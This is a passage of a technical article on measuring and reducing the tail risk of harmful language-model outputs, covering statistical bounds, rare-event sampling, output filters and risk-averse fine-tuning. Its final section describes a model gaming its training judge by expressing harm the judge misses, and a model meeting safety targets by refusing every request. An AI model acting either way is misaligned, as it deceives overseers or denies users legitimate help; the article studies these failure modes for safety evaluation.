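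They compared the methods on a system that identifies objects in photographs, with losses between 0 and 1. The observed expected shortfall was between 0.21 and 0.23. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov bound, which like DKW makes a uniform allowance, guaranteed only that expected shortfall was at most 0.971. Berk–Jones lowered this limit to 0.453 and the truncated version to 0.419, still about twice the observed figure. Some of this gap comes from a correction for choosing among many settings of the system with the same data.

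Thomas and Learned-Miller (2019), in *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk*, derived a bound specifically for expected shortfall. They wrote it as a reweighted sum of the sorted scores, and *Accelerated Online Risk-Averse Policy Evaluation in POMDPs with Theoretical Guarantees* (2026) shows that it equals the expected shortfall of a distribution shifted by the DKW allowance. *Bounding Conditional Value-at-Risk via Auxiliary Distributions with Bounded Discrepancies* (2025) describes the bound as the state of the art.

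The main advantage of Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound for safety scores is that it permits ties. An earlier bound, published by Brown in 2007, requires continuous scores with both a minimum and a maximum, while Thomas and Learned-Miller's upper bound needs only the maximum. However, their margin grows in proportion to 1/t and Brown's in proportion to 1/√t, so moving from t = 0.01 to t = 0.0001 multiplies their margin by 100 and Brown's by 10. *PAC-Bayesian Bound for the Conditional Value at Risk* (2020) calls the 1/t dependence suboptimal but describes the performance of Thomas and Learned-Miller's bound on data as very sharp.

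Thomas and Learned-Miller originally wrote that their upper bound did not depend on the maximum score, which would have made it ideal for rare catastrophes. *Concentration Inequalities for Conditional Value at Risk Errata* (Thomas, 2020) corrected this. The upper bound depends on the maximum score but not the minimum.

| Method | What it assumes about scores | Sample size |
|---|---|---|
| Standard error (Chen and colleagues) | Continuous, with a minimum and a maximum | Large samples only |
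| DKW, including Thomas and Learned-Miller | A maximum | Any |
| Berk–Jones | A maximum | Any |
| Brown | Continuous, with a minimum and a maximum | Any |

Chen and colleagues compared three of these approaches on toxicity scores for responses from the openly available model Llama 2 7B. They used each to calibrate a filter on about 6,000 prompts and measured the expected shortfall on about 4,000 others. All three kept it below the target. The standard-error method came closest, and its advantage grew as t fell from 0.5 to 0.1. The DKW and Berk–Jones bounds are more cautious partly because they hold for every weighted average of quantiles at once, including many that the evaluator never uses.

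This supports using the standard error when the tail contains many scores. At t = 0.1, 6,000 prompts give 600 tail scores. The comparison provides little evidence about tails with ten scores or none, where the large-sample formula can give an error of 0 and only the more cautious bounds remain valid.

Distribution-free bounds also assume that evaluators draw the test outputs independently from the distribution the model will face in use. In *Prompt Risk Control*, Zollo, Morrill and colleagues (2024) applied the bounds to language models and tested what happens when this assumption is false. They calculated an upper limit on median toxicity from ordinary conversations and checked it against prompts that people had written to provoke harmful answers. The actual median was 0.00083, which exceeded the limit of 0.00078.

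They then corrected for the change by estimating how much more common each kind of prompt was in the second set. The actual median was below the corrected limit, but that limit, 0.01541, was almost 19 times the median. The correction also works only if every prompt in the second set could have occurred in the first and is as likely to cause harm as before. A median is much easier to estimate than a tail average, so a similar correction for expected shortfall would need far more data.

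### Spending queries where they affect the tail

Evaluators can sometimes get a more accurate estimate from the same number of outputs by choosing which prompts to sample. Suppose all of Model B's catastrophes come from one hazard category that makes up 10% of prompts. If the evaluator uses all 1,000 queries on that category and then weights the results by 10%, the standard error at t = 0.01 falls from 22 to about 7. Sampling across all categories would take roughly 10,000 outputs to reach the same standard error.

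The statistician Jerzy Neyman worked out the general rule in 1934. If one query in a group changes the final estimate by an amount with standard deviation σ, then n queries in that group contribute σ²/n to the mean squared error. The total error is smallest when each group's share of the queries is proportional to its σ. For two groups with σ of 1 and 3 and a budget of 100 queries, an even split gives 1/50 + 9/50 = 0.20, while a split of 25 and 75 gives 1/25 + 9/75 = 0.16.

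Bourigault and colleagues extend this rule to agents that act over many steps. Their method, Tail-Influence Sampling, works only if the evaluator can start from any intermediate situation. In one of their tests, a language model answers a question and then repeatedly reviews its answer. Each review prompt contains only the question, the current answer, the stated confidence and an instruction, so an evaluator can write the prompt for "answer 3, confidence 0.8" without waiting for a complete run to produce it. The method then combines the results for all the situations into an estimated distribution for complete runs.

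The evaluator doesn't yet know the probabilities that σ depends on, so the method uses part of the budget for a pilot that samples every situation equally. It estimates each σ from the pilot and allocates the remaining queries accordingly. If the pilot misses a rare but damaging outcome, the situation that can produce it appears harmless and gets very few further queries. An "anchored" version guards against this by averaging each situation's share of the queries with a share based on how often runs visit it.

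The experiments estimate average performance in the worst 10% of runs. In CliffWalking, a standard test, an agent crosses a grid beside a cliff, and each move slips sideways two times in three. The test has 149 combinations of position and move to sample. With 400 queries per combination, the method's mean squared error was 76% lower than with complete runs of the same total length, 41% lower than with an allocation based on estimated visits, and 18% lower than with an allocation designed to estimate the mean. With only 50 queries per combination, the method was no better than the mean-based allocation because the pilot was too small.

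The plain method did worse in the language-model tests. Six models each answered 50 questions from MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult multiple-choice exam questions, and then reviewed their answers five times. For two of the models, the plain method's error was 1.38 and 1.77 times that of an even split. For all six, the anchored version's error was only 6% to 9% of that of an even split. Complete runs did nearly as well, at 6% to 13%.

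To test whether the focus on the tail was responsible, the researchers replaced the tail-based half of the anchored allocation with a mean-based one. When the scoring made confident mistakes nearly worthless, the tail-based version was clearly better in 23 of 24 comparisons. Under a standard scoring rule, it was clearly better in 11 of 18 and clearly worse in none.

The result was the opposite on FinQA, a set of numerical questions about financial reports. The mean-based version had the lower error in all 16 comparisons, and in 15 the difference was too large to attribute to chance. Serious errors were mostly rarer than the 10% tail, so targeting the tail could not help, and the tail-based shares were harder to estimate from a small pilot. The result held when the researchers added occasional calculator errors in a further test.

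The pilot can help decide between tail-based and mean-based shares. Bourigault and colleagues measured how far the two differed and set a threshold for using the tail-based shares. This rule picked the better design, or one not clearly worse, in 141 of 148 cases. Four of the seven mistakes came from FinQA with a model that almost always gave the same answers, so the pilot rarely included a failure.

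The method would be harder to apply to harmful outputs than it was in these tests. The researchers restricted each reply to one of a few answers and a confidence level, which let them calculate the expected shortfall exactly. They scored correctness rather than harm, and they name multi-turn safety evaluation as a target for later work. Their guarantees also assume that the probabilities stay fixed as the number of queries grows, so they don't cover failures that become ever rarer. If a catastrophic reply has a probability of one in a million in every situation, a few thousand queries are unlikely to produce one, however they are allocated. Evaluators would have to make such replies more common in the sample and then correct the estimate for that change, as in importance sampling.

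## Estimating the probability of failures too rare to sample

An evaluator can calculate expected shortfall without a list of scores, using only the probabilities of exceeding each level of severity:

ES(t) = q + (1/t) × ∫ P(H > x) dx, with x running from q to the maximum score

Here q is the value at risk, and the formula is another form of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. A score h greater than q passes every level between q and h, so integrating the probability of passing each level gives the average excess over q. In the earlier example of ten scores ranging from 0 to 9, with t = 0.2, q is 2. The exceedance probability is 0.2 between 2 and 3 and 0.1 between 3 and 9, so the integral is 0.2 + 0.6 = 0.8 and expected shortfall is 2 + 0.8/0.2 = 6, as before.

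The formula matters because some statistical methods can estimate exceedance probabilities for failures that an ordinary sample would almost certainly miss. A hypothetical Model E produces outputs that score 0, 1, 10, 100 or 1,000. One output in a hundred scores at least 1, and the table gives the probabilities of reaching the higher scores. At t = 0.001, the value at risk is 1.

| Step in score | Size | Probability of reaching the top of the step | Contribution to ES(0.001) |
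|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 10 | 9 | 0.0005 | 4.5 |
| 10 to 100 | 90 | 0.00001 | 0.9 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 900 | 0.000001 | 0.9 |

Model E's expected shortfall is 1 + 6.3 = 7.3. A sample of 10,000 outputs would contain about five that score 10 or more, enough for a rough estimate of the first row. But about 90% of such samples would contain no outputs that score 100 or more, and the estimated expected shortfall would then be about 5.5.

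No published study appears to have calculated expected shortfall this way for severe harms. Abhishek and colleagues average the scores they observed. Most research on rare failures estimates the probability of a single yes-or-no event. Eshra and colleagues work through several levels of severity, but they measure wasted computation rather than harm.

### Where direct sampling stops

Williams and colleagues ran simulations in which a new model continues real conversations, showing how much ordinary sampling can do. The sample reflects variation in both prompts and replies. The method needs records of real conversations but no access to the model's internal workings.

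*Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (Williams et al., OpenAI, 2026) analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. The median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5, so if the true rate were 10 in 100,000, such a forecast would be 15 or 6.7 in 100,000. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was 1.7 cases of calculator hacking per 100,000, when the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues trace most of their large errors to differences between the simulation and the live service. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

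Assuming that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as the simulation, because many rates hardly changed. The simulation did better in 8 of the 11 categories where the rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5.

OpenAI says the method can't be expected to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. For a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has about a 90% chance of containing no case. Williams and colleagues suggest including more conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the bias. They add that even this would not reveal failures that depend on a new capability if the old conversations give the model no occasion to use it.

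### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Importance sampling makes failures more common in the sample and then corrects for the change. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes an early application to language models, in which Wu and Hilton (2024) estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's most likely next one. They drew inputs from a distribution that favoured that result.

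Angell and colleagues instead hold the request fixed and estimate the probability of a harmful response. They sample k responses from an altered version of the model that produces harmful responses more often. If p(y) is the probability that the original model gives response y, and r(y) is the probability that the altered model does, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ h(yᵢ) × p(yᵢ)/r(yᵢ), with i running from 1 to k

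where h is 1 for a harmful response and 0 for any other. The ratio p/r is the response's weight. It reduces the influence of a response that the alteration made more common, so the estimate is correct on average as long as the altered model can produce every harmful response that the original can.

Suppose the original model has only two harmful responses to a request, with probabilities 0.00008 and 0.00002, for a total of 0.0001. In the altered model, their probabilities are 0.16 and 0.04. Both are 2,000 times as likely, so each has a weight of 1/2,000, or 0.0005. About 100 of 500 responses from the altered model will be harmful, giving an estimate of about 100 × 0.0005/500 = 0.0001. The standard error is about 9% of the true value. Direct sampling would need about 1.25 million responses for the same precision.

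Real savings are smaller because no alteration makes every harmful response more likely by the same factor. Angell and colleagues report that their estimates match those from direct sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and that 500 samples are enough for probabilities of about 0.0001. Without these savings, it had taken more than three million responses to find that Llama-3.1-8B eventually gave a harmful answer to 74% of the 313 requests.

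Importance sampling can give a wrong estimate without any sign of a problem. In the example, suppose the altered model gives the first harmful response with probability 0.1999 and the second with probability 0.0001. The model still fails 20% of the time, but the second response now has a weight of 0.00002/0.0001 = 0.2. About 95% of samples of 500 don't include the second response and give an estimate of about 0.00008. In the other 5%, a single appearance adds 0.2/500 = 0.0004 to the estimate, making it nearly five times too high.

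Yang and colleagues separate the two sources of error. Let R be the altered model's failure probability. The squared standard error, relative to the true probability, is

(1/k) × ((1 − R)/R + D/R)

where D measures how far the altered model changes the proportions of different failures. D is 0 if the proportions stay the same. In the second version of the example it is about 80, which gives a relative standard error of about 90%. An evaluator whose sample lacks the second response would calculate 9%, because all the observed weights are equal.

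Equal weights are harder to achieve for long responses. The weight of a response is the product of the ratios for its tokens, so small differences accumulate. If the altered model gives each of 100 tokens a probability 5% lower than the original does, the weight is (1/0.95)^100, or about 169. Angell and colleagues limit this growth by blending some of the original model's probabilities into the altered one and returning to the original model partway through the response, after which every ratio is 1.

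The published estimates could be checked only against direct samples of 10,000 responses per request, which cannot measure a nonzero probability below 0.0001. Even for a probability of 0.001, the 95% interval from such a sample runs from about 0.0005 to 0.0018. Some of the estimates are far smaller, including one of 5 × 10⁻¹² for the model Phi-4, which is too small for direct sampling to confirm.

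Yang and colleagues tested their own version of importance sampling on much rarer events whose probability they could also calculate another way. For example, they estimated how often a given token would appear in a response. A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, so even responses that don't contain the token help to estimate its probability. This gave them reliable reference values down to about one in a billion. For events rarer than one in 10 million, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as direct sampling, after accounting for the training of the altered model.

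With 128 samples per estimate on the small model GPT-2, the 95th-percentile error for these events averaged 1.2 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 16. That is accurate enough to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion. However, whether a token appears is much easier to define than a severe harm, and the researchers had a good guide for training the altered model in each case. They warn that if the guide overlooks some kinds of failure, the rest of the method can't find them.

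Expected shortfall would need estimates at several severities. An evaluator could reuse one set of weighted responses, replacing h with the graded score to estimate mean harm, or with max(0, H − x) to estimate the average excess over any threshold x. But an altered model that often gives moderately harmful responses may rarely give catastrophic ones, and those would then have very large weights.

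*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier et al., 2026) avoids this mismatch by sampling only from the original model. The method starts many responses to the same prompt, pauses them at intervals and continues more copies of those that seem to be heading towards a failure. Suppose ten partial responses each have a weight of 0.1 and one looks risky. The method might continue five copies of the risky one, each with a weight of 0.02, and five of the others, each with a weight of 0.18. The risky group still has a total weight of 0.1 and the rest 0.9, so the final estimate is correct on average even if the method is bad at identifying risky beginnings.

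The same responses also give unbiased estimates if the evaluator changes the definition of a failure, for example from a score of at least 10 to a score of at least 100. But these estimates may be too imprecise to use, because the method concentrated its sampling on the original definition.

### Climbing through rising thresholds

Engineers who estimate the chance that a structure will collapse often use subset simulation, which breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones. If x₁ < x₂ < x₃ are rising thresholds,

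P(H > x₃) = P(H > x₁) × P(H > x₂ given H > x₁) × P(H > x₃ given H > x₂)

Each factor can be large enough to estimate from a modest sample. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses the same decomposition to estimate the chance that a random input makes the model output a particular token. Eshra and colleagues apply it to whole responses with a method called RARETRAP.

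They tested ten openly available models, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. One of the behaviours they studied was producing extremely long responses, with severity measured in tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at its high reasoning setting, they began with 1,000 prompts. The longest tenth of the responses exceeded 878 tokens. They kept the 100 prompts behind those responses and made small random changes to them, rejecting any change that brought the response back below 878 tokens. This took 900 further queries and gave a new set of 1,000, all above the threshold. The longest tenth of that set exceeded 1,719 tokens, and the next round reached 8,118. In the final set, 33.5% of responses reached 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is

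0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335 = 0.000335

The whole procedure took 3,700 queries. Direct sampling with that many queries would be expected to produce 1.2 responses of 20,000 tokens. If the responses within each set were independent, the standard error would be about 17% of the estimate, and direct sampling would need about 100,000 queries to match that. The real error is larger because many prompts in a set are variations on the same few.

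The figure of "as few as 200 evaluations" that Eshra and colleagues give for RARETRAP applies only to behaviours with an estimated probability of at least 0.1, where the method stops after an ordinary random sample. That happened in 16 of the 40 tests on openly available models. The rarer behaviours took between 1,900 and 3,700 evaluations.

Subset simulation is unusually well suited to estimating expected shortfall. Its third set of responses for Claude Sonnet 4.6 represents the longest 1% of all responses, so the average length of that set estimates expected shortfall at t = 0.01. The average length of the next set estimates it at t = 0.001.

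Even without those averages, the thresholds bound expected shortfall. Because an exceedance probability never rises with x, its values at two neighbouring thresholds bound the integral between them. At t = 0.01 the value at risk is 1,719 tokens. The interval from 1,719 to 8,118 adds between 6.4 and 64.0 to the integral, and the one from 8,118 to 20,000 adds between 4.0 and 11.9. Expected shortfall is therefore between about 2,800 and 9,300 tokens, if one accepts the estimated probabilities and counts nothing beyond the cutoff, which the researchers set just above 20,000. More thresholds would narrow this range.

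These figures describe artificial prompts unlike those most users would type. The researchers turn a list of 200 random numbers into a string of 40 tokens from another language model's vocabulary, because they need a precisely defined distribution they can explore in small steps. The provider's safety filter blocked 73% of the initial prompts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The results also depend heavily on the choice of vocabulary. NVIDIA's Nemotron Nano 9B reached 20,000 tokens on 54.5% of prompts with its own vocabulary, but on only 0.93% with one from the Qwen3 family.

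Eshra and colleagues also compared RARETRAP with direct sampling in four cases, running it five times on each. In all four, the average of the five runs fell within the 95% interval from direct sampling. The researchers claim accuracy only for the range of probabilities in these tests.

Unlike importance sampling, the method needs only prompts and responses, so outsiders can use it on commercial models. For the openly available models, the researchers always took the most likely next token, so only the prompt varied at random. They could not do this with the two commercial models, whose responses also varied at random.

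Applying subset simulation to severe harm would require a score that rises before the catastrophe happens. Response length works this way because a response must pass 10,000 tokens before it reaches 20,000. But suppose all but one in a million of a model's outputs score 0 for harm. The first 1,000 outputs would then almost certainly all score 0, and the method could not choose which prompts to keep. Eshra and colleagues acknowledge that tied scores can bias their estimates. Even with a finely graded score, the search may miss a catastrophe caused by one kind of prompt if all similar prompts are harmless.

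### Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts

Another approach is to extrapolate from the worst observed results. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in a sample, provides some justification for this. Under fairly general conditions, the largest values follow one of three families of distributions (Gumbel, Fréchet or Weibull).

Jones and colleagues apply this theory to what they call a prompt's elicitation probability, p, which is the chance that a response to the prompt shows a given behaviour. Even if no response in a test is harmful, some prompts may have a probability of one in a million and others one in 10,000. These differences indicate how high the probability would be for the worst prompt in a much larger set.

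The researchers convert each p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which rises with p. If the scores have a Gumbel tail, a straight line relates high scores to the logarithm of how rare they are:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

where 1/n is the fraction of prompts with a score above ψ. They fit a and b to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger values of n.

For example, suppose the line passes through a probability of 10⁻⁶ for the top 1% of prompts and 10⁻⁴ for the top 0.1%. Making n ten times as large multiplies the exponent by two thirds, and because the line is straight, each further tenfold increase does the same. The forecast is therefore about 10^−2.67, or 0.002, for the riskiest of 10,000 prompts and about 10^−1.78, or 0.017, for the riskiest of 100,000.

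Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for information about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. For comparison, they fitted a log-normal model to all the prompts in the test, so ordinary prompts largely determine its forecasts for extreme ones.

| | Extreme value forecast | Log-normal forecast |
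|---|---|---|
| Average error, in powers of ten | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Share of forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

An average error of 1.7 powers of ten is a factor of about 50. The researchers also report that 72% of their forecasts were within a factor of ten. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the remaining 28% must have missed by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The method is therefore often accurate but occasionally very wrong, and it is impossible to tell from a single forecast whether it is one of the bad ones.

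It did better at a task closer to estimating exceedance probabilities. The researchers forecast what fraction of prompts would have an elicitation probability above a threshold that too few test prompts had reached to allow a direct estimate. In this task, the elicitation probability was the probability that the model would write a single informative keyword, assuming it had already written the words before it. The average error was about 0.8 powers of ten (a factor of six), compared with 3.3 to 4.0 powers of ten for the log-normal model.

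This reliance on stand-ins for harm is a serious limitation. Most of the experiments measure the probability of one specific harmful sentence or keyword, which is easy to calculate from the model's token probabilities but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller experiment with Claude 3.5 Haiku, the researchers sampled at least 100 responses per prompt and checked whether a keyword appeared anywhere. They correctly predicted whether the riskiest prompt would have a probability above 0.5 in 75% of cases. But 100 responses are too few to estimate a probability of one in a million, so this version works only if some of the tested prompts already fail fairly often. Angell and colleagues propose using importance sampling to estimate the probabilities that are too small to measure this way.

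The line is also fitted to only ten points, so a different set of test prompts can change the forecast considerably. The test may be too small for the points to follow a straight line yet. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts up to about three orders of magnitude beyond the test. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries but have not tested it at that scale. They also assume that later prompts come from the same distribution as the test prompts, which is false if attackers adapt to the model.

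### Assembling an expected shortfall for severe harm

The methods differ in what they treat as random and in how much access they require.

| Method | What varies | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling (Williams and colleagues) | Conversations and replies | Real conversations |
| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | Responses to a fixed request | The model's weights |
| Subset simulation (Eshra and colleagues) | Artificial prompts, and responses for commercial models | Prompts and responses |
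| Extrapolation (Jones and colleagues) | Prompts and responses | Token probabilities, or many responses per prompt |

Expected shortfall over a model's everyday outputs depends on both prompts and responses. An evaluator with access to the weights could draw prompts from real conversations and use importance sampling to estimate, for each prompt, the probability that the response exceeds each severity level. Averaging these probabilities over the prompts gives the exceedance probability in the formula at the start of this section.

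The number of prompts then becomes the main constraint, because a few risky ones can account for most of the average. Angell and colleagues had another model rewrite 309 of their requests in 25 ways each, without trying to make them more effective. For one request to Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful response was about one in a million with the original wording and 0.19 with the most harmful rewrite, so testing only the original would have put the risk about 200,000 times lower. Extrapolating from the riskiest prompts could help account for untested wordings, but it would add its own errors.

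These errors matter most at the top of the scale. In Model E, a score of 1,000 has a probability of 0.000001. An estimate ten times too high raises expected shortfall at t = 0.001 from 7.3 to 15.4, while one ten times too low reduces it only to 6.5. An evaluator could report a range based on the plausible error at each severity level, which would also show whether the rarest level determines the result.

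Rare-event methods estimate how often the judge reports a failure, so they don't correct for its false alarms. But importance sampling at least produces many flagged responses that people can check.

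## Using expected shortfall to filter outputs, choose prompts and train models

If a model's expected shortfall is too high, its developer can block some of its answers, change its standing instructions or retrain it. Researchers have built expected shortfall into methods for all three.

### Filtering answers

Conformal tail risk control, the method that Chen and colleagues developed, leaves the model unchanged and adds a filter. A classifier gives every answer a harm score, and the filter blocks answers that score at or above a threshold. Because the classifier may disagree with people about what is harmful, the method uses human ratings to set the threshold:

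1. Draw a set of calibration prompts and generate many candidate answers to each.
2. Have the classifier score every candidate and have people rate it.
3. For each possible threshold, find the candidates that score below it and record the worst human rating among them. If no candidate passes, the model refuses, which counts as 0.
4. Estimate the expected shortfall of these worst ratings across all prompts, and add 1.645 standard errors to get a 95% upper bound.
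5. Start from the strictest threshold and loosen it for as long as the bound stays within the target.

Suppose a prompt has four candidates with classifier scores of 0.1, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8 and human ratings of 0, 0.4, 0.2 and 0.9. At a threshold of 0.5, the first two pass and the worst human rating is 0.4. At 0.7, the third also passes and the worst rating stays at 0.4. At 0.9, all four pass and the worst rating rises to 0.9. Raising the threshold only adds candidates, so it can never lower the worst rating, even though the classifier ranks the second and third candidates in the wrong order. Expected shortfall therefore never falls as the threshold rises, and the search in step 5 can stop at the first violation. The developer may then show the user any candidate that passes, because the calculation used the worst rating among them.

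The true expected shortfall is guaranteed to meet the target with at least 95% probability as the number of calibration prompts grows without limit. The guarantee requires new prompts to come from the same distribution as the calibration prompts, but it holds even if the classifier agrees poorly with people. The paper's introduction describes the guarantee as holding for finite samples, but the theorem for this version covers only the large-sample limit. The theorem also assumes that ratings vary continuously, although every refusal scores exactly 0.

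For everyday use, Chen and colleagues recommend generating answers one at a time until one passes. This can undermine the guarantee, because the calibration allowed only a limited number of attempts. If only one answer in 1,000 to some prompt passes, the calibration would almost always have recorded a refusal and a score of 0, but the recommended procedure would eventually give the user an answer. A developer can avoid the problem by making the system refuse after the same number of failed attempts as in the calibration.

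A poor classifier mainly increases the number of answers the model has to generate. If a quarter of the answers to a prompt pass the filter, the model has to generate four on average to get one that passes. Chen and colleagues measured this effect with 10,000 prompts from a toxicity dataset and 40 answers to each from Llama 2 7B. They removed low-quality and repetitive answers and kept at most 32 per prompt. Rating those for the 6,000 or so calibration prompts could have taken up to 192,000 human judgements, so the researchers used an existing toxicity classifier in place of people. The filter used versions of that classifier retrained on skewed data. The rank correlation between their scores and the original classifier's stand-in human ratings ranged from 0.57 to 0.78, and the model needed to generate fewer answers as the correlation rose. The standard-error bound also required fewer answers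 than the two more conservative bounds, DKW and Berk–Jones.

The experiment used tail fractions of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1, so its results are not evidence about rare catastrophes. If none of the calibration prompts led to a harmful answer, the standard-error bound would be 0 and the filter would let everything through. By contrast, the DKW bound is too conservative. With only 6,000 prompts, it is uninformative at t = 0.01, so even a model that refused every request would miss the target.

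### Choosing a system prompt

Prompt Risk Control, the earlier method from Zollo and colleagues, applies similar bounds to system prompts, the instructions a model receives before each conversation. The developer writes several candidates, tests them on the same sample of user queries and calculates an upper bound on the chosen risk measure for each one. The developer then rejects any candidate whose bound exceeds the limit and picks the most helpful of the rest.

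Testing more candidate prompts raises the chance that an unsafe one passes by luck. With 20 candidates and an overall error probability of 5%, a standard correction limits each bound's error probability to 0.25%, which makes the bounds looser.

The method can limit expected shortfall, but the researchers' chatbot experiment limited value at risk. They tested 20 system prompts on 3,500 queries with Flan-T5-XXL, an openly available Google model. To pass, a prompt had to give 95% confidence that at least 92.5% of answers had a toxicity score of 0.05 or less. The prompt with the highest average helpfulness failed. With that prompt, the model's answer at the 92.5th percentile of toxicity recommended a bomb to a user who had asked how to sabotage a roller coaster. With the most helpful prompt that passed, the model refused the same request.

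This limit applied to value at risk, so it left the worst 7.5% of answers unrestricted. Whichever measure the developer chooses, every candidate might fail. If so, Zollo and colleagues suggest improving the model before release.

### Training on the worst outputs

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The chatbot generates answers, a second model trained on human preferences scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Developers usually aim for the highest average score.

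*Risk-Averse Fine-tuning of Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Dinesha and colleagues, 2025) trains models on their lowest-scoring answers. Training starts with whole batches of answers and gradually narrows to the lowest-scoring ones, because a model trained only on its failures from the start has few good answers to learn from.

The experiments used GPT-2 and GPT-J, which are old and small by current standards. One task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone. For the most negative openings, GPT-2's average sentiment score (higher is better) was −0.44 after tail training and −1.16 after ordinary RLHF. The standard deviations over three training runs were 0.51 and 0.37, so this difference is uncertain. On two tasks that called for non-toxic text, the gains were smaller but more consistent. The tail-trained model also became slightly worse at predicting ordinary positive reviews.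 All these figures are averages over the hardest prompts rather than the worst outputs, so they do not measure expected shortfall.

Training on a tail discards most of the generated text. At t = 0.05, training uses about 26 answers from a batch of 512. At t = 0.001, it uses an average of about one answer from every two batches. If one answer in 10,000 is catastrophic, about 95% of 512-answer batches contain no catastrophic answer.

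*Return Capping* (Mead, Costen and colleagues, 2025) describes two further problems. The training ignores the best outputs, so the model can't learn from them. The training also has no signal when every output in the tail is equally bad. This could happen often in safety training, because the entire tail scores 0 when a batch contains no harmful outputs.

Mead and colleagues keep the whole batch but treat every output milder than a threshold v as if it scored v. In terms of harm, training then minimises the average of max(H, v). This works because of the Rockafellar–Uryasev formula. If its threshold x is fixed at the value at risk of the best achievable model, training can only reduce the average excess over x, and minimising that excess is the same as minimising the average of max(H, x). Developers don't know this value in advance, so the method estimates it from recent batches. It consistently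 did better than discarding the milder outputs in standard tests such as a betting game and a maze. It was not tested on language models, and it can't learn from a catastrophe that is missing from the batch.

### One model for several tail fractions

Risk-conditioned fine-tuning, which Liu and colleagues published in September 2026, uses the same formula. A small additional network learns the threshold x for each prompt and tail fraction t, while the language model learns to reduce the excess over x. The language model also receives t as an input. Another small network uses t to blend five sets of adjustments to the model's attention layers, which relate the words in a text to one another. This adds about 1% to the number of parameters in Pythia-70M, a very small model used in the main experiments.

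The researchers trained the model at t = 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 and tested it at values in between. The table shows the average harm score over the worst fraction t of answers on a task designed to reduce harmful answers. Lower scores are better, and scores can be negative.

| Model | t = 0.2 | t = 0.4 | t = 0.6 | t = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.83 | 2.66 | 2.60 | 2.38 |
| Original model with t stated in the prompt | −0.98 | −1.17 | −1.46 | −1.63 |
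| Trained only at t = 0.9 | −5.57 | −6.62 | −7.55 | −8.74 |
| Trained only at t = 0.1 | −8.48 | −8.68 | −9.06 | −9.14 |
| Adjustable model | −8.54 | −8.71 | −9.08 | −9.19 |
| Separate model for each t | −8.58 | −8.73 | −9.10 | −9.21 |

The adjustable model and the model trained only at t = 0.1 both nearly match models trained separately for each value of t. The adjustable model is never more than 0.06 points ahead of the t = 0.1 model, and the standard deviations over five runs are about 0.2, so the ability to adjust t brought almost no benefit on this task. There is stronger evidence of a benefit on the film-review task. At t = 0.8, the adjustable model scored 0.90 for positive sentiment and the model trained at t = 0.1 scored 0.79, although the results varied widely between runs.

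Liu and colleagues acknowledge that a scoring model is an imperfect substitute for human judgement and that training may exploit its errors. They also warn that someone could deliberately raise t to make a model less cautious. For areas such as medicine and law, they recommend limiting users to a tested range of t, logging their choices, and keeping separate safety filters and human oversight.

Developers can also use the method in *Beyond Expectations* (Wang, Du and colleagues, 2025) to specify the improvement they want at any quantile of one or more measures of quality.

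### What can go wrong when expected shortfall is the target

Training against a judge reduces only the harm that the judge detects. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are catastrophic and the judge correctly scores them 100, while another 1% are just as bad but the judge scores them 0. If training eliminates the first group, the reported expected shortfall at t = 0.05 drops from 20 to 0, but the true figure drops only from 40 to 20. If the model instead learns to express the same harm in ways that the judge misses, the true figure stays at 40.

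Chittepu and colleagues provide some evidence on how well such gains carry over to another judge. The scoring model used in training rated 97% of the tail-weighted model's answers as safe, compared with 93% for the model trained to limit average harm. They then compared the two models on HarmBench prompts not used in training, with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. The tail-weighted model was less harmful in 28.6% of comparisons and more harmful in 24.9%, a gap well within the variation between training runs. The advantage may have shrunk because the judge or the prompts changed.

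Liu and colleagues also found gains when they used Google's Gemma 4 as a second judge. It never rated the original model above the adjustable one on the harm-reduction task. Developers can guard against exploitation of the scorer by evaluating with a judge not used in training and by having people check some outputs that all the judges rated as harmless.

A model can also lower its expected shortfall by being less useful. Chen and colleagues point out that a model can meet any target by refusing every request. In the experiments by Chittepu and colleagues, the tail-weighted model was less helpful than the model that limits average harm, although this does not show that it refused more often. Prompt Risk Control addresses the problem by choosing the most helpful option among those that meet the limit, and the same approach works for trained models. Evaluators can also report how often a model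 refuses harmless requests.

Harm can increase below the cutoff without affecting the target, as it did when Chittepu and colleagues' tail-weighted model reduced average harm in the tail but increased mean harm overall. A limit on the mean would prevent this, and smoother weights might too. When the team used exponential weights, which give mild outputs some influence, the weighted harm fell by about twice its standard deviation over three runs. Mean harm did not clearly change, and helpfulness was about the same as for the model that limits average harm.

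Developers who choose t after seeing the results can pick a value that favours their model. The DKW and Berk–Jones bounds partly protect against this because, for a finished model, they hold at every t simultaneously, so a reader can check values the developer left out. The standard-error bound is valid only for a t chosen in advance.

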